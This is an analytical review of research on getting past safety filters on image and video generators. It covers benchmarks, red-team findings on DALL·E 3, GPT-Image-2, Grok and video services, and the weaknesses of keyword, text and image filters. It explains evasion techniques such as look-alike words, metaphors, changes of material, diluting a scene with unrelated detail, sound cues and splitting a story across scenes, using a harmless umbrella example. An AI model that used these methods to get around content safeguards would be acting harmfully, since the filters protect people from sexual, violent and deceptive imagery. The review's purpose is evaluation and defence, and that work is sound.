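If a service bans the word "umbrella", a video of a billboard that shows "UMB" and then "RELLA" would belong in the last group, and a filter that checks each frame separately would allow both halves.

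The benchmark has 5,151 prompts. Miao and colleagues took or adapted 2,841 from public collections, had GPT-4 write 1,558, and produced 752 with attack programs. Only about 15 per cent of the prompts come from deliberate evasion methods, so the results mostly show how models respond to openly forbidden requests. The published comparison of nine models used 689 of the prompts, with one clip per prompt from each model. The copyright results are consistent with a set of only 21 prompts, in which case one clip would change a model's score by almost five percentage points.

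GPT-4o received one frame per second of each clip, along with the prompt and an instruction to judge only the frames. A score above 50 per cent counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers also watched the full clips, with at least three assigned to each. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.775 and ranged from 0.896 for public figures to 0.627 for linked elements.

Correlation can hide a consistent bias, because two judges can rank clips alike while one is always harsher. For all nine models, GPT-4o's ratings showed less gore and more unsafe linked elements than the volunteers' ratings did. For Kling, a Chinese video model, the rate of copyright violations was 85.7 per cent in GPT-4o's ratings and 38.1 per cent in the volunteers'. Such a judge may be reliable enough for comparing models, but finding the actual rate requires the human figures.

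Sampling one frame per second can also miss brief content. If an umbrella is visible for a quarter of a second at a random moment, the sampled frames will miss it about 75 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues defend the interval by arguing that the models of 2024 produced slow, gradual changes and that GPT-4o mostly agreed with people who had watched the full videos. That defence weakens as clips become faster and more eventful. He, Hou and colleagues argue in *TEAR* that evaluation methods built for static images and text can't capture harms that depend on the order of events.

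Average unsafe rates, as judged by the volunteers, ranged from 18.9 per cent for Open-Sora-Plan to 61.9 per cent for Open-Sora, both open models. Miao and colleagues attribute much of Open-Sora-Plan's low rate to weak generation. The public figures in its clips, for example, were often unrecognisable. The low rate is therefore not evidence of effective filtering.

In the benchmark's first version, which covered four models, volunteers judged about 50 per cent of Open-Sora's clips from pornographic prompts to be unsafe. Open-Sora had no filter. The rate was 30 per cent for Pika, which filtered prompts, and 1 per cent for Gen2, which filtered finished clips. For politically sensitive prompts, Pika's rate was 14 per cent and Gen2's was 67 per cent, apparently because Pika's filter recognised political keywords. The comparison suggests that each filter protected only against the kinds of content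 its builders had anticipated, but it can't isolate the filters' effect because the generators also differed.

The two versions also report very different results for the same model, which is a reason for caution. In the first, volunteers found time-based violations in about 3 per cent of clips from Open-Sora 1.1. In the final version, the model scored between 36 and 94 per cent on the three time-based categories. The switch from GPT-4 to GPT-4o as the judge can't explain the difference, because the human ratings changed too. The most likely cause is a change in the prompts, which would mean the earlier result depended more on the test set than on the model.

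Later benchmarks have adapted to video services, many of which now accept a starting picture as well as text. The two together can convey something that neither conveys alone. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests five such models with 392 pairs of a prompt and a start frame. It also scores how well each video matches its prompt, which helps to distinguish a model that resists a request from one that fails to depict it.

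### Why results on older models do not carry over

Much of the research on evasion used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 and 2023, because anyone can run them for free and inspect every part. Kharlapenko and colleagues took three attack methods with very high published success rates on models of this kind, reproduced the results on local models, and then ran the same methods on DALL·E 3.

| Method | Local model, published | Local model, reproduced | DALL·E 3, human-verified |
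|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| MACPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% |

Weak judges can't account for these zeros, because the methods' own judges also found no successes on DALL·E 3. Either the service had always resisted these prompts or OpenAI had since strengthened it. The reproductions are good but not exact. For PGJ and MACPrompt, the language model that originally wrote the prompts now refuses the task, so the researchers had to use another one.

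Another project, DREAM, had published prompts developed against Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kharlapenko and colleagues sent 2,048 of them to commercial services. Under Gemini's scoring, 0.8 per cent succeeded on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model.

Part of the difference comes from the filter alone. On a local system, the researchers changed only the threshold of the output filter. An attack program trained under a lax threshold produced forbidden pictures 13 per cent of the time, but it produced none under a strict threshold. A published success rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of generator, filter and threshold, and a company can quickly change any of these.

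Old results can also make newer systems look safer than they are. In the first version of T2VSafetyBench, attack prompts full of optimised gibberish were less effective on Open-Sora because it couldn't interpret them. That safeguard was accidental, and a stronger generator might lack it. A service that blocks every old prompt may still let new ones through, as the next experiment on DALL·E 3 demonstrated.

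### White Circle's test of current services

RISE, White Circle's automated search for prompts that evade filters, tested DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. It submitted each prompt three times and counted the prompt as a success if at least one picture broke the rule. For nudity, it made 2,500 exploratory attempts per service, then 1,500 more that concentrated on the approaches that had worked best.

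The table gives the second-stage results for nudity and the reported results for four other categories. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded according to Gemini, then that percentage corrected against human labels.

| Service | Nudity | Self-injury | Graphic violence | Hate | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4 → 13.3 | 1.8 → 0.9 | 10.1 → 5.4 | 69.9 → 32.9 | 21.4 → 10.1 |
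| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8 → 9.5 | 50.5 → 47.0 | 54.9 → 20.9 | 33.6 → 21.3 | 15.0 → 9.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1 → 3.3 | 14.3 → 11.2 | 38.1 → 19.1 | 51.7 → 31.0 | 12.3 → 7.4 |

Evasion succeeded more often on the two newer services for self-injury and graphic violence, but less often for nudity, hate and suicide. The rate for nudity on GPT-Image-2 was a quarter of that on DALL·E 3. This conflicts with *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report on the research, in which Kern (2026) states that newer models are thought to be even more vulnerable to forbidden nude pictures.

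The rise for self-injury and violence is probably real, although the researchers used a different language model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts in those two categories, because the usual one had found too few violations. The switch should have raised DALL·E 3's figures, so it doesn't explain why they are low. The rise may have occurred because companies have concentrated on nudity, where the rule is clearest, while the generators have become better at depicting injuries, but the experiment can't test this.

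The corrected figures are more reliable for some categories than for others. People individually checked the nudity successes and the DALL·E 3 self-injury successes. For the rest, the researchers estimated the rate by multiplying Gemini's rate by its precision on a labelled sample. For nudity, this method's estimates can be compared with verified figures. It gives 3.4 per cent for GPT-Image-2 and 8.8 for Nano Banana 2, close to the verified 3.3 and 9.5, but 16.4 for DALL·E 3, where the verified figure is 13.3. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to show that Nano Banana 2 has a serious weakness on self-injury, but not to rank services whose rates differ by a few points.

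It also leaves out the violations that Gemini missed. On DALL·E 3 pictures about suicide, Gemini's recall was only 0.37. If the same proportion held for whole prompts, the 10.1 per cent in the table would rise to about 27 per cent. For graphic violence, where recall was 0.84, the same adjustment would add about one percentage point.

Most of the prompts came from an automated search that learned from thousands of earlier attempts, so these rates are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would encounter. The 1,500 attempts in the second stage involved at most 500 prompts, and 3.3 per cent of 500 is about 16 successes. GPT-Image-2 ran at its default moderation level. Developers can choose a much more permissive setting, which should produce higher rates.

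White Circle's 3.3 per cent is not comparable with the figure of just under 1 per cent that OpenAI gave for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI counted pictures across all its categories, while White Circle counted prompts in one category and allowed each prompt three attempts. Counted by picture, White Circle's rate could be as low as 1.1 per cent. The two tests also used entirely different prompts.

White Circle's policy was to coordinate with the affected companies before publication. It is withholding the successful prompts and the search strategies but plans to release the judging criteria for nudity, violence and self-injury. Outsiders will then be able to check how it judged pictures in those categories, but not repeat the attacks exactly.

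### Mindgard's findings on ChatGPT and Grok

In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, told the BBC that the latest public version of ChatGPT would produce sexualised pictures and scenes of graphic violence in response to a simple prompt. They had slightly altered a widely shared prompt meant to produce funny results, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

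OpenAI said it had taken action after the BBC contacted it. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) describes new safety measures to block such requests, but reports that, according to the researchers, small changes in wording could still produce disturbing pictures. Mindgard later wrote that a follow-up audit had reproduced the behaviour with only a minor change to the prompt, and that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix.

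Both accounts can be true. A company can block a reported prompt and its close relatives within days while the generator remains able to produce the content. If that happened here, the fix has the same vocabulary gap as a list of banned words, because it blocks the reported wording but misses other ways of requesting the same content. Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from such stories, but a forbidden picture from a live service is evidence of evasion no matter who obtains it. The picture doesn't show how often evasion succeeds. Measuring that would require a fixed set of prompts and a count of every attempt, including the failures.

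In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Mindgard found that Grok would create pictures of nude women or bloody body parts even though the prompt never explicitly asked for them. Because the jailbreak worked on products from two competing companies, a quirk in one company's filter is unlikely to explain it. The DREAM prompts, by contrast, had almost entirely failed to carry over from Stable Diffusion to commercial services.

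## Substituted words and added visual description

Mindgard's prompt to Grok did not explicitly request what Grok drew. A user can avoid naming forbidden content in two ways. Semantic substitution replaces the flagged word with another word or phrase. Visual cues are added descriptions of a texture, style or setting that steer the image towards the forbidden content without mentioning it. Neither method needs technical skill, and both produce prompts that read as ordinary English, so a check for gibberish won't catch them.

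### Synonyms, look-alikes and metaphors

If a service bans pictures of dogs, its operator can easily add the synonym "hound" to the keyword list. "Boxer" is harder because it also means an athlete. Banning the word would block every request for a boxing match, but allowing it lets "a boxer asleep on the hearthrug" get past the list. A filter that evaluates the whole sentence has a better chance of catching the prompt, but may still give it a low score if the filter's training examples mostly used "boxer" for people. The generator also has to resolve the ambiguity, and a good one can do so from the word "hearthrug". Early generators sometimes combined both senses of a word in one image, so this prompt might have produced a dog in boxing gloves.

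A look-alike is a different thing with the same appearance. On the umbrella-free service, a user might ask for "a woman on a wet street holding a huge black mushroom by its stalk". The prompt contains no listed keywords, and a filter that compares meanings also accepts it, arguably correctly, since the sentence is about a mushroom. That leaves the output filter, which has an advantage because an image classifier is more likely to flag the mushroom the more it looks like an umbrella.

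But image classifiers also miss many harmful pictures. In the 2023 contest for innocent-looking prompts, Quaye and colleagues combined seven classifiers by taking the highest score any of them gave. The combination still missed a harm that people saw in nearly 10 per cent of the pictures. The researchers suggest that these pictures differ too much from the classifiers' training examples, or that the harm is too subtle.

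A metaphor names the subject only figuratively, as in "each commuter carries a private roof against the rain" for umbrellas. The prompt contains no blocklisted word, and Zhang and colleagues attribute text classifiers' failures on metaphors to their having learned to refuse more literal language. However, the generator must be able to interpret the metaphor to draw the right thing, so a guard model that first works out what "private roof" means can identify the subject too.

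### From "visual synonyms" to perception-guided substitution

As early as 2022, OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 2 called look-alikes "visual synonyms" and gave the example of ketchup in place of blood. The Cybernetic Forests essay *The Freudian CLIP* quotes the card's warning that the line between innocent and deliberate uses of such prompts is "hard to draw and highly contextual".

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) defined visual synonyms as benign words that can produce content the company wants to moderate, citing a 2012 paper on retrieving photographs of landmarks. The card called them a weakness of input classifiers and a reason to have several layers of protection. It distinguished them from unsolicited content, which also comes from benign words but which the user did not intend to produce. Testers also obtained pictures of public figures by using words that suggested who they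 were without naming them. The card called this "the synonym effect", although a description of a person isn't a synonym or a look-alike.

The idea became an automated method in August 2024, when Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, gave it a formal definition. Let P(w) stand for how the thing named by w looks to people, and S(w) for what w means as text. A replacement r for a flagged word w should satisfy

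Sim(P(w), P(r)) ≈ 1 and Sim(S(w), S(r)) ≪ 1,

where Sim is a similarity with a maximum of 1. "Brolly" fails the second condition because it means the same as "umbrella". The giant mushroom comes close to meeting both.

Under this definition, a word list and a meaning filter both fail because the list checks spelling and the filter checks S, while the rule is about P. Huang and colleagues point out that the operator can't solve this by banning the replacement words, because people need them for ordinary requests. A ban on "mushroom", for example, would block requests for cookbook illustrations of mushrooms.

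PGJ's reported average success rate of 91.5 per cent across six generators is a bypass rate, which counts the prompts that got past the filter without measuring how many pictures broke a rule. On Stable Diffusion XL, PGJ and all four rival methods scored 100 per cent, which suggests that there was no working filter to bypass. On DALL·E 3, PGJ scored 72 per cent, compared with zero in White Circle's later test. Even allowing for changes to the service between the tests, a gap this large shows that a bypass rate can mean little.

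The researchers also tested the language model GPT-4o as a filter, with a general instruction to look for harmful content. From the text alone, it missed 12.2 per cent of 1,000 openly harmful prompts and 43.8 per cent of their rewritten versions. Some of the misses may be correct verdicts. In one published example, the method changes a couple being harassed into a couple being questioned, and a picture of people being questioned may not break any rule.

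*From Explicit-to-Implicit* (2026) found the same loss of meaning when it tested 500 prompts on newer generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image). Look-alike prompts passed the text check 72.9 per cent of the time, but a judge could recover the original scene from the wording in only 37.0 per cent of cases. The paper treats this as a defect, which is a little unfair because the second condition requires a change of meaning. The pictures are a better test, and the paper rates 64.1 per cent of them harmful, the joint lowest figure among the six methods it compared.

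### Comparing the kinds of substitution

Most papers test one kind of rewording, using their own prompts and judge. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) compared several on the same material. Its benchmark has 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from violence to company logos. For the evasion test, the researchers took 50 prompts from each category, rewrote them with published methods and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind various filters. They generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if a vision-language model found the forbidden content in either one.

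The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, averaged over the categories. "Attributes" means describing a thing's shape, colour and parts instead of naming it.

| Filter | Original prompt | Attributes | Look-alike | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 2 | 10 | 22 | 41 |
| Text classifier | 19 | 27 | 27 | 52 |
| Image classifier, sexual content | 67 | 75 | 75 | 79 |
| Image classifier, other harms | 47 | 56 | 57 | 54 |
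| All four together | 0 | 3 | 5 | 25 |

Against the keyword list, the success rate rose from 0.02 to 0.22 with look-alikes and to 0.41 with metaphors. A method that inserts optimised nonsense words, which isn't in the table, reached 64 per cent against the list but only 23 per cent against the text classifier. Nonsense words hide only the spelling, so a classifier can still detect the meaning, while metaphors hide both. Look-alikes mostly failed when all four filters worked together, as one would expect, because they leave the appearance unchanged.

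The image classifiers seem almost unaffected by rewording largely because each missed so much to begin with. But for explicit sexual pictures, which one of them was designed to catch, the attacks' success rate rose from 14 per cent to 32 per cent with look-alikes and 58 per cent with metaphors. The rewording evidently changed how the pictures looked, so the output filter's errors depended on the prompt.

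The 2 per cent starting point makes the keyword list look better than it is, because the researchers built the list from the benchmark's own prompts. The list includes everyday words such as "bag", "store", "dirt" and "power", so it would refuse many harmless requests. The paper gives no false positive rate for it.

With the same list, an average of 11.9 per cent of prompts succeeded on the full benchmark, and 22 per cent of those about weapons and conflict. In the supposedly random sample of 700, none of the 50 weapons prompts succeeded, which chance can't plausibly explain. If the true starting rate is nearer 12 per cent than 2, look-alikes roughly double the success rate instead of multiplying it by eleven.

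Several members of the team also developed the metaphor method that performed best, so a replication by another group would be useful. The ranking seems believable because it follows from the input each filter checks, and metaphor's lead over look-alikes is large against both text filters. However, the percentages were measured on a generator from 2022, and earlier attempts to transfer results from it to commercial services mostly failed.

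### Texture, framing and long scenes

Added description does not need a substitute for the forbidden word. In April 2026, Mustafa and colleagues, a team led from the University of Nottingham, classified the kinds of description that ordinary users add and matched most of them to the filter stage they exploit.

Some prompts describe an object's texture and material without naming it. "Wet black nylon, taut between thin metal ribs" describes an umbrella and leaves the generator to infer the object. In a related approach, the user changes the material, for example by requesting a marble carving of a small dome on a slender shaft. The prompt then resembles a request for sculpture, which filters rarely refuse.

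Some prompts present the request as art or education. A user might ask for "a Japanese woodblock print of travellers caught on a bridge by a sudden shower", or for a museum wall chart on how people have kept dry through the ages. Mustafa and colleagues argue that such prompts exploit the check on meaning because they closely resemble legitimate requests. Operators hesitate to tighten the filter because many of these prompts are legitimate.

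DALL·E 2's filter was strict enough to block harmless prompts. A medievalist tried the system on 48 short texts that the poet Prudentius wrote around the year 400 to describe biblical paintings. The resulting essay, *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words* (2025), reports that many of them contained prohibited words. Cybernetic Forests reports that the service at one time blocked "Soviet" as too political.

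Testers of DALL·E 3 told OpenAI that asking for particular changes in photographic style got them past some refusals to make misleading realistic pictures, and made other pictures more believable. In those cases, the style added to the harm, because a picture that looks like a real recording is more likely to deceive.

Another class of prompt changes adds an innocent explanation for what the picture will show. For example, a prompt might describe a woman who is taking a lampshade to be mended and holds it over her head by its long stand. The text filter receives a description of a lampshade, but the picture shows a woman under a dome on a stick, because a generator can draw the object but not the reason she is carrying it. Mustafa and colleagues call this ambiguous action substitution and think it can mislead both the check on meaning and the check on the picture.

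Long scene-setting dilutes the forbidden content with unrelated detail. Rando and colleagues described this in 2022 for Stable Diffusion's original checker, which compared the embedding of the finished picture with those of forbidden concepts. They found that the extra detail reliably weakened the checker, and one of their diluted prompts got past it about half the time. The embedding summarises the whole picture, so each added object moves it further from the forbidden concept.

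A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the embedding of a picture were the sum of n vectors of equal length, one for each thing in the picture, all at right angles to one another. Its cosine similarity to any one of them would be

1/√n,

so the score of a picture falls by half when the number of things in it goes from one to four.

The sum is √n times as long as any single vector, while its overlap with that vector stays the same, so the score is divided by √n. If an umbrella by itself scored 0.28 and the threshold were 0.19, a picture that also contained a bus, a shop front and a bicycle would score 0.14 and pass. Real embeddings don't weight everything equally, but added objects still lower the score.

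Rando and colleagues suggested dividing the picture into parts and checking each one. OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 3 supports this approach. An early version of its classifier for sexual content caught 1 of 64 difficult test pictures, many of which had only a small offending area. OpenAI then made several improvements, including training the classifier on pictures with a small offending area pasted in and checking three crops of each picture. The improved classifier caught 50 of the 64.

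### How the generator fills in what the words imply

People who write captions seldom mention everything in a picture. A photograph captioned "rush hour in the rain" may contain thirty umbrellas, and a generator trained on many such pairs learns to associate umbrellas with that kind of scene. When a prompt describes the rest of a scene but leaves out an object that pictures of that kind usually contain, the generator adds it.

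If the generator follows the frequencies in its training data, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of the combined effect of several details. Suppose 40 per cent of pictures of crowded, rainy streets contain umbrellas, which is odds of 2 to 3, and raised fists are five times as common in the pictures with umbrellas as in those without. Mentioning raised fists multiplies the odds of an umbrella by five, to 10 to 3, or a probability of 77 per cent. If dry shoulders are four times as common in the pictures with umbrellas, and the two details are otherwise unrelated, mentioning both raises the probability to 93 per cent.

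*From Explicit-to-Implicit* tested descriptions of harmful scenes built up one element at a time, starting with only the person who acts. As elements were added, the share of descriptions that passed the text filter fell only slightly, from 92.6 to 88.3 per cent. Human ratings of how harmful the pictures were rose from 1.49 to 3.94 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Generators also fill in details when nobody is trying to evade a filter. The DALL·E 3 card describes a prompt about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park. Adding the word "Japanese" changed the man, as intended, but also the blurred scenery behind him. An early version of the system sometimes drew recognisable public figures even after ChatGPT had removed their names from the prompt. In one case, ChatGPT had replaced LeBron James's name with "a professional basketball player", and the system still drew a famous face.

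More capable generators seem more likely to turn a risky prompt into a risky picture. With no filter in place, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky pictures for 79 per cent of prompts across all 14 categories of *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, and Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 92 per cent. The researchers attribute the rise to better handling of subtle cues and of relations between objects, as in scenes of theft.

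Part of it comes from their method, because they kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. But three other recent models that weren't used to select the prompts also scored between 88 and 90 per cent.

### The Nottingham study's results

Mustafa and colleagues tested five classes of prompt change that a person can make in plain language, without software: artistic or educational framing, detailed lifestyle scenes, changes of material, and ambiguous actions. On Stable Diffusion, they generated four pictures per prompt and counted a success if at least one showed forbidden content and passed the checks. Changes of material worked best, with an average success rate of 71.5 per cent across three safety checkers. The strongest optimised method, in which a program refines the prompt, averaged 86.6 per cent.

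With one picture per prompt, the same class averaged 51.6 per cent. If every prompt had been equally likely to work, four tries would have raised that to about 95 per cent. The actual figure was much lower, which means some prompts worked nearly every time and others almost never.

The paper has several reporting errors. According to the text, the comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the results are labelled 1.5. The averages for the team's own classes don't match the underlying figures. For lifestyle scenes, the three checkers' rates average 45.5 per cent, but the paper gives 35.5. The error for changes of material is only 0.1 points, so the main comparison still holds.

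The team made 150 attempts per class on each of four newer systems, Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. Changes of material succeeded between 69.3 and 74.0 per cent of the time, and the other classes between 49.3 and 69.3 per cent. Four of the twenty rates can't come from 150 attempts, because they would require half a success, but they would fit 300. Even if the counts are right, each rate has a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points, which is too wide to rank the systems.

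More seriously, the paper reports no success rate for unaltered requests on these systems, so readers can't tell how much the rewording added. It also doesn't identify the exact versions tested, and for Qwen it cites a model that interprets images but doesn't generate them.

The success rates are also surprisingly high and similar across companies. The Nottingham team reports 50 to 71 per cent on Gemini with prompts written by hand, though White Circle's automated search got forbidden nudity from Google's Nano Banana 2 with only 9.5 per cent of its prompts. Mustafa and colleagues read the similarity as a sign that the filters share a weakness in handling context.

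A generous definition of success would produce the same pattern and seems the likelier explanation for much of the gap. The team used existing checkers and its own inspection to decide what counted as a success, and it acknowledges that other people might judge differently. The study is good evidence that unskilled rewording sometimes works on current services, but its percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often.

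### When the picture only resembles the forbidden thing

Whether some of these attempts succeeded depends on how one reads the rule. In the picture of the woman with the giant mushroom, most people would call the object an umbrella if its cap were thin, black and shiny, whatever word the prompt used, but nobody would if it had gills and a fleshy stalk.

Unlike a photograph, a generated picture doesn't record a real object, so only the pixels and the prompt can indicate what it depicts. Huang and colleagues show a cup of red liquid that could have come from a request for blood, watermelon juice or paint. People who see the picture later won't have seen the prompt, which is a good reason for a service to judge the picture by its appearance. But the service must then also refuse it to the person who wanted juice.

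The purpose of the rule settles some cases. If the service bans umbrellas because seeing them distresses people, a mushroom that looks like an umbrella is just as harmful. If the ban protects a manufacturer's design, the mushroom matters only if it copies that design.

Whether an image still breaks a rule is hardest to judge when the prompt changes the subject's material, since a marble umbrella is both a sculpture and umbrella-shaped. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* counts nudity as forbidden "regardless of context or artistic intent", so a nude statue would be a violation there, while a service that makes exceptions for art would allow it. The same benchmark makes a finer distinction in its category of terrifying pictures, which includes horror clowns but explicitly excludes playful ones.

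It would help to count ambiguous pictures separately. If 40 of 100 pictures show an umbrella, 35 show an obvious mushroom and 25 could be either, a researcher can report 40 per cent umbrellas under a narrow rule and 65 per cent under a broad one that includes the ambiguous pictures.

An operator has to choose one verdict for each picture, but it can use more evidence than a later viewer has. The monitor described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card checks both the generator's input text and the resulting picture. Such a monitor could reasonably allow a picture of a breakfast table when the text mentions "watermelon juice". The same words in a prompt about a crime scene would suggest that the user wanted the juice to look like blood.

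## Sound cues and storytelling in video prompts

Unlike a still picture, a video clip has a sequence of events and often sound, so a prompt can describe the noise something makes, or what happens before and after it, without mentioning the thing itself. The generator may still show it, because generators add things that usually go with what the prompt describes, such as umbrellas on a rainy street.

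### How a described sound changes the picture

Suppose a video service forbids rain, and a user asks for "an empty village square at dusk, thunder rolling overhead". The prompt doesn't mention rain, but footage with thunder usually shows a storm, so a model trained on captioned footage will often add rain.

Let R mean that the clip shows rain and T that the prompt mentions thunder. Suppose 10 per cent of outdoor clips show rain, and captions mention thunder for 20 per cent of the rainy clips and 1 per cent of the dry ones. If the model follows those frequencies, Bayes' rule gives

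P(R | T) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69,

so the mention of thunder raises the probability of rain from 10 to 69 per cent. A film style can have the same effect. If black-and-white detective films are three times as common among the rainy clips as among the dry ones, and style and thunder are otherwise unrelated, asking for that style as well raises the probability to 87 per cent. The clip doesn't need a soundtrack for this to work, because the sound reaches the generator as words.

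*SPARK* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on this idea, originally called VEIL. Its prompts combine a neutral scene, a sound and a film style. The paper's formula makes the probability of the forbidden event proportional to the product of its probabilities given each of the three, without correcting for how common the event is to begin with. In the example, the probability of rain is 69 per cent given thunder alone and 25 per cent given the film style alone. Multiplying them as the paper does yields 43 per cent, which is lower than for thunder alone even though the style makes rain more likely. Dividing each product by the base rate, 10 per cent for rain and 90 per cent for dry weather, restores the 87 per cent.

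This mistake doesn't affect the experiments. More importantly, the researchers never examined any training captions, so they are only assuming, though plausibly, that models learn to link sounds with events. Their best evidence is that removing the sound lowered success on Hailuo, a Chinese video service, from 53 to 20 per cent for both pornographic and violent requests. But these figures come from only 15 requests per category, and elsewhere the paper gives 93 and 80 per cent for the complete method on samples of the same size. Removing any informative detail might also have lowered success, so a better test would have replaced the sound with an equally suggestive visual detail.

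### VEIL's results

The researchers ran 700 forbidden requests from T2VSafetyBench, 50 in each of 14 categories, on three open models and four commercial services. GPT-4 judged one frame per second of each five-second clip. In a separate test on 210 requests, GPT-4 also screened the prompts before generation. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Service | Unaltered requests | VEIL | VEIL, GPT-4 check | Next best method, GPT-4 check |
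|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse | 28 | 52 | 14 | 4 |
| Hailuo | 33 | 60 | 27 | 10 |
| Kling | 35 | 58 | 20 | 4 |
| Seedance | 34 | 52 | 30 | 6 |

The 30 per cent for Seedance is probably an error. The paper also lists results for the 14 categories, which are equal in size, and for Seedance these average 24 per cent. For the other three services, the averages are within a percentage point of the table's figures. VEIL still did clearly better than its rivals with the GPT-4 check in place, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

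VEIL also generated five or six clips per request on average, compared with one for each unaltered request. On the three open models, which had no filters, it raised success rates only from 42–49 per cent to 45–55 per cent. Extra attempts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the much larger gains on the commercial services. Evading filters probably accounts for part of those gains.

It is less clear which filters VEIL evaded. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen, Ying et al., 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, lists a prompt filter for Pixverse and Seedance but only an output filter for Hailuo and Kling. Yet VEIL gained 27 points on Hailuo and 23 on Kling, compared with 24 on Pixverse and 18 on Seedance. Either Hailuo and Kling had prompt filters that outsiders failed to detect, or the new wording changed the clips in ways that the output filters missed.

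The later paper reports a success rate of only 44 to 48 per cent for VEIL on the same services, but it probably reuses at least some of the earlier figures. Of its 56 category results for VEIL, 17 are identical to the earlier ones and the other 39 are all lower, whereas a fresh run should produce some increases. The averages for unaltered requests also match exactly, even though Chen and colleagues report examining twice as many frames per second.

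VEIL's success rate was 82 to 94 per cent for pornography, but only 20 to 28 per cent for public figures and 16 to 28 per cent for copyright. This fits the explanation based on probabilities, since a noise or a film style can suggest a kind of event but rarely a particular face or cartoon character.

### Are the prompts innocent in every part?

Experiments by Ying and colleagues support the claim that the individual words in these prompts are mostly harmless. They go further than this evidence when they argue that the scene, the sound and the style are each harmless, and that the harmful meaning emerges only inside the video model. If that were true, a filter that reads only the prompt would find nothing harmful.

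When the researchers added a strict keyword list on Hailuo, VEIL's successes fell only from 39 to 36 of 45 requests, while successes with unaltered requests fell from 22 to 3. VEIL's prompts evidently contained few words that an operator would think to ban.

GPT-4 did much better than the list because it could interpret the words together. Its check reduced VEIL's success rate on pornographic requests from between 82 and 94 per cent to between 6 and 27 per cent. GPT-4 received only the text, so the text must have contained some sign of the intent. The check made little difference for disturbing content, where success rates were 38 to 44 per cent without it and 27 to 47 per cent with it. GPT-4 may have failed to detect the intent of those requests, or may have classed such content as acceptable. The paper doesn't report how many harmless prompts GPT-4 would have refused.

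Another result also counts against the stronger claim. VEIL uses a language model to score how malicious its own prompts look. When the researchers set a very strict limit on this score, success dropped sharply, which they attribute to the overly sanitised language that remained. The prompts therefore had to be somewhat suggestive to succeed.

When the researchers removed the neutral scene, success on Hailuo fell to zero in 9 of the 14 categories. They attribute this to a filter flagging the sound and style when no plausible setting surrounds them. If so, the combination of sound and style is not harmless by itself. A simpler explanation is that a prompt without a scene gives the generator little to draw.

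Thunder is an ordinary sound in a village square, but anyone who reads about it will expect rain, and a language model can predict rain from it too. The operator has to decide how suspicious to be of a sound. In the example, 31 per cent of the clips with thunder would be dry, and a filter that refused every mention of thunder would block those too.

### Stories spread over scenes

A longer prompt can spread an event over several scenes. Suppose a service forbids videos of people jumping a queue. A user might describe a man joining the end of the line at a bakery, the other customers looking at their phones, and then the same man paying at the counter before anyone else. Each scene is acceptable, but together they show a man jumping the queue.

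*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of narrative on five commercial services, using 220 requests in 11 categories from T2VSafetyBench. Between 68.6 per cent (Sora 2) and 84.1 per cent (Hailuo) of the requests succeeded when rewritten as narratives, compared with 30.5 to 40.9 per cent when unaltered.

Much of that difference comes from repetition, because the split requests had up to 15 attempts. With a single attempt, splitting raised success from 33.1 to 42.7 per cent on Google's Veo 2 (73 to 94 requests) and from 40.9 to 56.4 per cent on Hailuo (90 to 124 requests). The effect is real on Hailuo but could partly be chance on Veo 2.

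Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Each series of attempts ended as soon as GPT-4o scored a clip at least 60 out of 100. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one harmless clip in 20, and its errors were independent, 15 harmless clips would produce at least one false success 54 per cent of the time. The threshold was lenient, too. In the scoring instructions that Ying and colleagues print for the same kind of test, a clip that scores 60 partly meets the definition of unsafe and may be ambiguous.

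Repeated attempts can also get past a good filter. OpenAI reported that its filters for Sora 2 stopped 95.1 per cent of clips with violence or gore. If all 15 attempts produced such a clip, and each independently had a 4.9 per cent chance of passing, there would be a 53 per cent chance that at least one got through. Lee and colleagues report 95 per cent for violence on Sora 2, so repetition can explain only part of the difference. A broader definition of violence may explain the rest.

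The researchers also tested LTX-Video, an open model without a safety filter, and the success rate rose from 41.3 to 82.3 per cent. The gain must therefore have come from the extra attempts or from prompts that specified more clearly what to show. The same thing presumably inflates the results for commercial models.

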